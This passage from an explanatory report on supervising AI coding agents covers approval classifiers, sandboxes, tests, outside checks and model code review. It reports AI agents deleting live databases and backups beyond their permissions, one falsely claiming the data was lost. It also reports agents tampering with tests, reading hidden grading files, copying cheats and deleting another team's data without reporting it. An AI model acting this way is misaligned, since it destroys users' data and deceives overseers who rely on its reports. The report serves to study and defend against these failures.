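|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Auto mode | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Auto-review | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| 1,053 prompts with clearly dangerous commands | Auto mode | 11% | Anthropic |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Auto mode | 17% | Anthropic |
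| Actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | Auto mode | 81% | Ji and colleagues |

The rates differ so much mainly because the tests differ. A classifier does well when the command itself looks dangerous, but badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. Danger can also lie in files that the command uses. For example, "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, an approver built for such cases. Caper runs each command in a sandbox that it can restore, then gives a model a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper undoes it.

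On 682 tasks that invited harm, an agent with no approver caused harm in 19.7%. With each of five approvers that judged the text of commands, the rate was between 14.8% and 18.8%, and with Caper it was 6.7%. On a second set of 102 tasks, the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of these tasks with Auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Caper blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. When the same model had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

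Wu and colleagues tested their own system and ran each task once. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier, so their numbers for auto mode may not match those for Anthropic's product. Caper also reduced the share of the 682 tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% to 48.6%. It can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't try out a command that deletes data on someone else's server.

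Auto mode has since become the starting mode on the remaining Claude Code plans, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A settings file inside a project can't switch a session to the mode that skips all checks, which matters because an agent can edit the project's files.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building software, when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it himself.

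The freeze failed because the agent could still write to the live database. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. If they had already been separate, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing). It found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the live database and its backups at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), caused a 30-hour outage.

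In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the token had been created to manage web domains. Railway offers tokens that cover only one project or environment, but this one gave access to the whole account. The deletion would have failed if the token had been limited to the staging environment, or if a sandbox had hidden the token from the agent or blocked connections to Railway.

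Railway's website already held deleted data for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but deletion requests sent by programs took effect at once. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion. The delay helps even if the agent, the token and the approver all fail. The web shop's maintainer could get similar protection by giving the agent a test database with invented customers, keeping the live password off its machine, and storing backups under an account it can't reach.

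## How much do tests and outside checks recover?

Permission rules and backups limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't show whether the web shop's export contains the right orders. Checking that requires comparing what the program does with what the maintainer wanted. The agent usually tries to do this itself by writing tests.

### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

A test runs code and compares the result with an expected one. When one agent writes both the code and the test, it bases both on the same reading of the request. Suppose the maintainer wants the export to cover "last month", meaning the previous calendar month, and the agent takes this to mean the past 30 days. It writes a query for the past 30 days, then writes a test with one order from 10 days ago and one from 40 days ago, and expects only the newer one in the file. The test passes, but the export is still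 wrong. A test can expose a misreading only if its expected result doesn't depend on the same misreading.

In BOBA-Bench, a passing test run barely lowered the chance of a miss. Cuadron and Gupta found that 59% of silent misses came after a passing test run, and their figures imply that about 61% of correct submissions did too.

The tests may still help the agent, because it can fix the mistakes they reveal before it submits, and the benchmark counts only the mistakes that remain. Nobody ran the same chains with agents that couldn't write tests, so the number of mistakes the tests prevent is unknown.

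### One message after each failure

Cuadron and Gupta then tried a minimal outside check. If a hidden test failed after any of the first 19 requests in a chain, they gave a fresh session the latest specification again and told it that "the repository does not satisfy the previous specification". The agent had one round to repair the code before the next request and wasn't told which test had failed.

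This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The table compares one attempt per chain with and without the message, so its first column differs slightly from the eight-attempt averages reported earlier.

| Model | Chains complete, no message (%) | Chains complete, with message (%) | Chains with a regression, no message (%) | Chains with a regression, with message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
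| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 21.1 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 69.6 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8 | 63.9 | 42.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1 | 53.9 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 67.1 | 31.1 | 34.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9 | 52.9 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7 | 46.8 | 43.2 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 50.0 |

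The gains range from 1 to 22 percentage points. Only the three GPT models had gains small enough that they could be due to chance; the other seven models' gains were larger than that. GLM-5.3 was among the weaker models when left alone but came close to Claude Opus 5 once it received the message, so the best model for unsupervised work may not be the best choice for a team that checks its models' work.

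The share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 points, because a repair can break something else. The researchers attribute this to the fresh session, in which the agent has to work out how the code works before it can fix it. The message can also direct the agent to the wrong request. When GPT-5.6 rewrote the decorators in cleo, the new test for request 9 passed and two tests from request 8 failed. Under this procedure, the agent in the repair session would receive the specification for request 9 and might find that the code already met it.

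Even with the message, between 26% and 55% of chains ended incomplete. The check in this experiment was also better than most teams could arrange: it ran after every request, covered all earlier ones and raised no false alarms. Running it took a median of 16 to 17 seconds and cost an estimated tenth of a cent in computing time. That estimate excludes writing the tests, which usually costs the most. The repair rounds also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

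In a separate experiment with five models, Cuadron and Gupta kept one session open for the whole chain and sent the message directly to that session. The models repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes in one round. The next request failed 23% to 31% of the time after an unrepaired mistake and 3% to 12% of the time after a repair, which was no more often than after work that had passed the first time. Some of that difference may be because the mistakes that agents repair are in easier parts of a project.

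When the researchers sent the message after every failure in these open sessions, completion rose by 8 to 16 points. GPT-5.6 gained 15 points, compared with 1 point when fresh sessions did the repairs. The two experiments define a complete chain differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that a supervisor who finds a mistake should report it to the session that made it, if that session is still open.

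### Telling the agent what failed

A supervisor can keep rejecting the agent's work without explanation until the agent gets it right, or can name the tests that failed. Cuadron and Gupta compared these approaches, using two models in open sessions and two in fresh ones. The starting mistakes differ between the two kinds of session, so the figures can be compared within a column but not between columns.

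| Share of misses repaired (%) | GPT-5.6, open session | Kimi K3, open session | Claude Opus 5.5, fresh sessions | GPT-6.1 Sol, fresh sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare message, one round | 30.0 | 29.5 | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| Bare message, up to four rounds | 47.6 | 52.6 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| Bare message, up to eight rounds | 53.9 | 58.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Failing tests named, one round | 46.4 | 46.8 | 44.5 | 37.1 |

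Naming the tests once worked about as well as three bare rejections in open sessions, and much better than even four in fresh sessions. Further rounds also helped less and less. No round after the fourth repaired more than another 3% of the misses, and over 40% remained after eight rounds. The misses that remained took a median of 73 to 78 model calls each, while a successful repair took fewer than 20.

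The agents received only the names of the tests, not their code, but a name like "test_export_excludes_other_customers" can tell an agent the rule it missed. Naming the tests in fresh sessions also led the agents to change more code, so about 12% of these rounds broke something that had worked, compared with 5% to 7% after a bare message.

### What false alarms cost

A person who tries out a feature will sometimes reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect by running 100 chains in open sessions with a supervisor that caught every failure but also rejected a fixed share of correct submissions at random.

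| Correct submissions rejected | Chains complete, GPT-6 Astra (%) | Chains complete, GPT-5.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 60 |
| 10% | 64 | 58 |
| 20% | 58 | 54 |
| 30% | 61 | 46 |
| 40% | 53 | 49 |
| 50% | 53 | 47 |
| No supervisor at all | 49 | 44 |

With 100 chains per cell, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear. Supervisors that wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work lowered results by at most two points. When they rejected half, most of the benefit disappeared, and needless repairs took up about a third of all model calls.

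A single false alarm did little harm because the agents usually changed something that didn't matter. They broke correct work less than 2% of the time. False alarms did more harm in fresh sessions. At a rate of one false alarm in ten, between 3.5% and 11.4% of the needless repairs broke a passing test, depending on the model. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share of chains with a regression rose from 28% with an accurate supervisor to 41%. A maintainer who suspects a mistake can report it with little risk while the session is still open, but once the session has closed, it is worth taking a few minutes to confirm the suspicion first.

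### Checks that operate the program

Most of the tests described so far call individual pieces of code. An agent can also check the finished program by using it, as Anthropic's evaluator does when it clicks through pages.

At OpenAI, the team whose product Codex wrote began to do this when people could no longer test changes as fast as Codex made them. Lopopolo describes how each change gets its own running copy of the application, which Codex operates through Chrome DevTools, the browser's inspection tools. Codex captures the page before and after an action and watches for errors. If it finds one, it changes the code, restarts the application and repeats the same steps. When fixing a bug, it records one video of the failure and another of the corrected behaviour, and a person can watch both without reading any code.

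Codex can also search the copy's logs, measurements such as response times, and traces of each request's path through the program. This lets an engineer set targets that a program can measure. One of Lopopolo's examples is that the service must start in under 800 milliseconds. The agent can't misjudge whether it has met such a target as easily as it can with a test it invented, because a person chose the number and a tool measures it.

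Checks on the running program should catch some mistakes that narrower tests miss, such as new code that is correct but never called. Lopopolo doesn't report how many mistakes these checks catch, and warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment in tools.

Testing the Export button in a browser is not enough to catch the leak, because a file containing other customers' orders would still look like a normal list. The logs might show that the query returned 40,000 rows for a customer with 12 orders, but the agent would have to notice this and find it odd. The maintainer can add a rule that the file must contain exactly the orders on that customer's own page. A program can check this without inspecting the code, as long as the test database holds several customers.

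### Cheating on the checks

An agent can also deliberately pass a check without doing the work. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines this reward hacking as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". It differs from a silent miss, where the agent may believe that its code is right. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked.

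*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a test environment that shows how a coding agent can cheat on tests. The agent works in a folder that holds its solution, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, and it can edit all three. It can copy the expected answers into its solution or change the script so that every test passes. The researchers looked for cheating with hidden test cases, a model that judged the code, and a program that detected edits to the test files. The model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear-cut cases, and adding the hidden tests improved detection only a little.

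Cheating can spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions promised that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In a long run, each session reads what earlier ones left behind, so a maintainer who finds a cheat should probably remove it from the code and the notes rather than mark it as wrong.

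An agent can get around a check without editing a test. In the first version of their false-alarm experiment, Cuadron and Gupta accidentally gave the agent access to files that listed which alarms would be false. GPT-5.6 opened at least one of these files in 13% to 19% of attempts. It resubmitted its work unchanged after 11% of the false alarms, compared with 1% when the researchers hid the files and repeated the experiment. Hidden tests and grading records therefore belong on a machine the agent can't reach. In BOBA-Bench, the grader runs in a separate container and receives only the code the agent has committed.

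### What Gray Swan's scenarios show

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the broadest recent comparison of how often models cheat, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

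Besides tampering with tests, cheating in these scenarios includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A maintainer could easily meet something like this in ordinary work.

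Faisal writes that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which would make about 125 runs per model. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra would then correspond to one run, and the rate for the two Claude models to about five. That difference could easily be chance, and the margin of error for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

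The percentages don't predict how often an agent will cheat when working on a web shop. A scenario can measure cheating only if it gives the agent an opportunity to cheat, and nobody knows how often ordinary requests offer one. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so a maintainer can't judge how closely they resemble a particular project. The scores are most useful for choosing between models or deciding how carefully to guard the tests.

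Reports from users are closer to daily work but harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking, 45 as test tampering and 1,566 as agents doing more than the user had asked. Nobody has verified the reports, and users can complain only about what they notice, so an agent that quietly weakened a test would rarely be reported.

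A low cheating rate also doesn't mean the work is correct. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about one run in 25 in Gray Swan's scenarios, yet it left a third of BOBA-Bench's chains incomplete.

### Where to check

Few maintainers can test everything an agent does. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to run or try a feature before they request anything that builds on it. In the web shop, all three later features reuse the export function, so the maintainer gains most by checking it right after the agent adds the Export button. It takes a few minutes to sign in as two test customers, download a file as each and look in each file for the other customer's orders.

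If the check fails, the maintainer should describe what happened instead of just writing "this is wrong". A description such as "Customer A's file contains customer B's orders" takes seconds to type and helps the agent about as much as the name of a failing test.

The maintainer should then have the comparison of the two files turned into an automatic test that runs after every later request, since agents often break working features. The test can stay in the repository where the agent can read it, as long as a person must approve any change to it.

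The data feed for partner firms needs its own check before the first delivery, because it sends customers' orders to other companies and the maintainer can't take them back. The check can use invented orders and a test address in place of a real partner. Without that risk, it could wait until the pull request, since nothing else builds on the feed. A misnamed column in the spreadsheet can wait until someone complains.

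## Can a second model catch the mistakes?

A maintainer who can't try out every feature can have another model session review each change before merging it. The reviewer starts with an empty context window, so it hasn't followed the reasoning that led the author to a mistake. It can be the same model as the author or a different one.

### How a model review works

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review product, describes a typical design. A review starts when someone opens a pull request, after each new batch of commits, or on request, and then goes through four steps:

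1. Several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem.
2. A verification step checks each suspected bug against what the code actually does and drops those that don't hold up.
3. The system removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity. It separates bugs to fix before merging from minor issues and from bugs that were there before the change.
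4. It posts each finding as a comment on the line in question.

For the Export button, one agent might report that the database query seems to return every customer's orders. The verification step would then check whether anything else restricts the result, such as a rule in the database. If nothing does, the finding is kept.

A team can add its own rules in a file called REVIEW.md, which the harness gives to every reviewing agent. One rule in Anthropic's sample file, "Database queries are scoped to the caller's tenant", fits the web shop almost exactly. A tenant is a customer whose data must stay separate. Anthropic also suggests requiring reviewers to cite a file and line for any claim about how the code behaves, so that they don't guess from a function's name.

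The product never approves or blocks a pull request, though a team can write a CI rule that reads the findings and blocks the merge. A review that crashes or times out doesn't block anything either, so a maintainer who finds a pull request without comments in the morning should check that the review finished.

Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, after using it internally for months. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and people were skimming many changes. The reviewer found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. It flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. A review takes about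 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

The share of changes that get comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure how many bugs still get through. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which is encouraging, though some may have ignored wrong comments without marking them.

### Why OpenAI preferred few false alarms

OpenAI trained its Codex reviewer to miss some bugs rather than raise many false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, however good it is technically. They express the value of showing a developer one finding as

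P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10 through needless changes and lost trust. A finding with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. One with a 10% chance has an average saving of 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer shouldn't report it. Under these assumptions, a finding is worth showing if its chance of being right is above about 21%.

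The answer changes when a bug could do a lot of damage. If leaking customers' orders would create 100 hours of work for the web shop, even a warning with a 10% chance of being right is worth nearly ten hours. A reviewer tuned for few false alarms may therefore suit ordinary bugs but report too few possible leaks. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance between false alarms and missed bugs through written instructions.

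The post also reports that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

OpenAI's usage figures are from late 2025, so they describe much older models. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues warned that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

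### Recall, precision and the Youden index

Three measures describe how good a reviewer is. Recall is the share of real mistakes it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The Youden index, devised for medical tests, is the share of wrong changes it rejects minus the share of correct changes it rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1 on this index, and one that guesses scores 0.

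The table shows four imaginary reviewers judging 100 changes, of which 20 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes rejected | Correct changes rejected | Recall | Precision | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 67% | 0.70 |
| Rarely objects | 6 of 20 | 1 of 80 | 30% | 86% | 0.29 |
| Flips a coin | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 20% | 0 |

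A reviewer that rejects everything would come first if reviewers were ranked by recall alone, and ranking by precision alone would favour one that rarely objects. Unlike precision, the Youden index doesn't change when mistakes become rarer.

### Finding bugs that people had found

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, presents CRBugBench, the largest recent test of recall. Its 1,800 tasks are real pull requests, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company.

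The researchers took some of the bugs from human reviewers' comments that the code's author had acted on before merging. They found the others by tracing the lines repaired in later bug fixes back to the pull requests that had introduced them. In a spot check of 40 bugs, 37 were real and could be detected from the available information.

The reviewing agent gets the pull request and the repository as it was at the time, without being told that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, most severe first. Three judge models then vote on whether any of the first five describes the known bug. These are results for the open-source tasks:

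| Reviewer | Caught, of bugs people found before merging (%) | Caught, of bugs people found after merging (%) | Average findings per review | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6 | 64.2 | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 46.6 | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6 | 49.0 | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9 | 47.8 | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 2.3 | $1.22 |

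Across both kinds of bug, the best result rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, which came out five months later. Models released since then may do better.

The bugs found after merging matter most to a team that already has human reviewers, because human reviewers missed them. In the open-source tasks, people caught half the bugs before merging, but only because of how the benchmark was put together. Opus 5 would have caught 64.2% of the other half, bringing the total to 82.1%. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody noticed, so the share of all bugs caught is probably lower.

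Results were up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. The web shop's leak is partly this kind of bug, because the reviewer has to know the rule about customers' data.

Reviewing models usually find the right file but often fail to identify the bug. Six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent about three quarters of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. In a task from the browser-testing tool Selenium, a code comment and the pull request's description both described behaviour that the code didn't have, and every model accepted them as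 accurate. A comment above the export function that reads "returns the logged-in customer's orders" could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

Models also miss vulnerabilities in security reviews. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each model caught between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and all eight missed 23 of them. A finding counted only if it explained the actual cause. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in the right file but explained it incorrectly. A developer who sees that the explanation is wrong may well dismiss the report and leave the real flaw in place.

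Running more reviewers in parallel is an expensive way to improve recall. In CRBugBench, the standard prompt limited GPT-5.6 Sol to important findings. Asking for a more comprehensive list raised its recall to 71.3% and 54.0% for the two kinds of bug, at $1.36 and $1.81 per review. Combining five independent reviews under the standard prompt gave 70.4% and 53.6%, at $8.07 and $11.47. Asking for more made little difference with Opus 5, which already reported more findings.

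### Judging finished work

In BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta tested a harder task, judging whether a piece of work is correct. For each of ten models, they took 109 wrong implementations that the model had submitted as done and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt by the same model. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. A reviewer could make up to 60 model calls and write and run tests before accepting, rejecting or abstaining.

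| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted (%) | Correct work rejected (%) | Youden index | Pairs judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 | 0.15 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 | 0.08 | 9.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 6.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 41.5 | 0.04 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 | 0.01 | 8.6 |

Seven of the ten models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Neither group did much better than chance. The last column counts pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one. Reviews that ended without a decision count against the Youden index, so GLM-5.3's index is lower than the first two columns alone would give.

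About 9% of submissions in BOBA-Bench were silent misses, or roughly 86 in every 1,000. Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, would reject about 20 of those 86 and miss the other 66. It would also reject 71 correct submissions, so nearly four in five of its rejections would be false alarms. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the experiment used only requests that the author sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and easier requests may also be easier to judge.

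Reviewers' own tests rarely distinguished wrong code from correct code. Reviewers ran such tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but the wrong version failed and the correct one passed in only 2% to 13% of pairs. A reviewer can also misread a request, just as the code's author can. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' own correct code passed only 30% to 56% of these test suites.

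Changing the prompt can make a reviewing model stricter without making it better at telling correct code from wrong code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had five models judge code against a written specification without running it. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models accepted wrong code less often but could reject correct code far more often. The paper's remedy is to run tests on both the original code and the model's proposed fix to see whether the supposed bug makes any difference.

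### Why the two results differ

Claude Opus 5 found most of the known bugs in CRBugBench but accepted 89% of the wrong work in BOBA-Bench.

The biggest difference is that CRBugBench doesn't penalize false alarms. Every task contains a bug, and a reviewer that lists five problems gets full credit if one of them matches, even if the other four aren't real. In BOBA-Bench, half the implementations are correct, and the reviewer has to decide whether each one is. Yang and colleagues didn't run their reviewers on sound pull requests, so nobody knows how many of those would also have received five plausible complaints. A team that blocked every pull request Opus 5 commented on might block most of its correct ones too.

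*OpenCodeReview* (2026) measured the trade-off between catching more issues and giving developers more comments to read. Its own review tool had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%. Claude Code, running two other models, reached a recall of 23% to 29%, but its precision was only 7% to 8%, so a developer would read about 13 comments for each one that matched a known issue. Some of the other comments may have been valid but missing from the list of known issues.

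The bugs also differ. Someone had noticed and described every bug in CRBugBench. The mistakes in BOBA-Bench remained after the model that wrote the code had tested it and fixed the problems it found, so they are the kind that models tend to overlook. Some may have been impossible to spot, because BOBA-Bench's hidden tests sometimes required more than the specification did.

Whether a person or an agent wrote the code may also matter. BOBA-Bench uses only code written by agents, while CRBugBench's pull requests go back to 2015, before coding agents existed. Trębacz and colleagues found that, however much computing time OpenAI's reviewer had, it caught a larger share of known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex.

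No experiment has separated these explanations, but the results are compatible. Reviewers seem good at suggesting where a person should look and bad at deciding whether the work is finished. If a reviewer comments that the export query returns every customer's orders, the maintainer can confirm it in a minute, but the maintainer learns very little from an approval. Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, would leave people out of the process only for narrow pull requests where a mistake would do little harm.

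### What developers do with the comments

A review helps only if someone acts on it. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 review comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left in 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

The researchers counted 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) as useful. They excluded comments that agents had resolved themselves and added those where a developer wrote something like "fixed" without marking the comment as resolved. The 71% probably overstates how many comments led to a change, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. OpenAI counted code changes and got about 50%.

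The rates don't show which reviewer is best, because adding a sentence to the documentation is usually easier than fixing a defect. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which more often suggested a different approach or better documentation.

Developers rarely explained why they ignored a comment. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments got a reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions and found that in 114 the developer had accepted the comment after all. In 112, the code was that way on purpose. For example, a reviewer objected to how a program wrote its logs, and the developer replied that this was intentional. In 67, the comment was wrong, and in 12 the agent had overlooked an existing fix. In most of the rest, the developer disagreed, wanted more discussion, passed the work to someone else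 or put it off.

Experienced contributors accounted for 81 of the 112 cases where the code was intentional. They know the reasons behind a design, but the reviewing model has access to those reasons only if someone has written them down. A maintainer who keeps rejecting the same comment could add the reason to REVIEW.md.

Developers resolved 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. Some of that gap may arise because agents can more easily write a fix for a simple problem.

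A reviewer can also make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although judge models rated 78% of its comments as useful. The best systems, which used older models such as GPT-5.2, found about a third. A team can test its own reviewer similarly, on past pull requests that turned out to contain bugs.

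More comments don't necessarily make a better review. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,416 comments by automated reviewers on 4,532 pull requests written by agents. Pull requests with more comments took longer to merge, and their comments were less relevant on average. Both correlations were weak, and large changes may attract more comments and also take longer to merge. Still, a developer with twenty comments to read can easily miss the one about customers' data. Anthropic's sample REVIEW.md limits minor comments to five per review.

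## Does a different model review better, and can review do harm?

Limiting minor comments makes a review easier to read, but it doesn't help with bugs the reviewer misses. Teams can add more reviewers to catch those. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a setup in which several agents vote on each bug that parallel reviewers report. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that all these agents are Claude, so they share any blind spot Claude has.

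### How shared blind spots weaken a vote

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of faults. If they miss faults independently, only 2.7% get past all three (0.3³). If they always miss the same faults, 30% get through, as with a single reviewer. The middle row of the table assumes that the reviewers succeed or fail together on half of all faults and independently on the rest.

| Reviewers' misses | All three miss the fault | At least two of three miss it |
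|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| Shared on half of all faults | 16.4% | 25.8% |
| Always shared | 30% | 30% |

The last column is for a team that acts only on findings that get at least two of three votes. Even with independent reviewers, the team misses more than a fifth of faults, so a majority vote is better for discarding false alarms than for finding bugs.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth: N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). At a correlation of 0.5, as in the middle row, three reviewers are worth 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

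Repeated runs of one model seem to fail in the same places. When paddo replayed real changes from a large codebase, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any developer passed.

Models from different developers also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually accurate. A team that chooses strong reviewers from different developers therefore gets less independence than it might expect.

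A majority vote can do worse than the best single model when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Code review isn't multiple choice, but models in BOBA-Bench also often made their first mistake at the same request.

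Review models from three companies can also miss the same problem because they all lack the same fact, such as who may export which orders in the web shop.

### Fresh context, a different model or a stronger one

A team that adds a second model as a reviewer usually changes three things at once. The reviewer hasn't seen the coding agent's conversation, it was trained differently, and it may be better at finding bugs. A team that knew which of these helps could avoid paying for the others.

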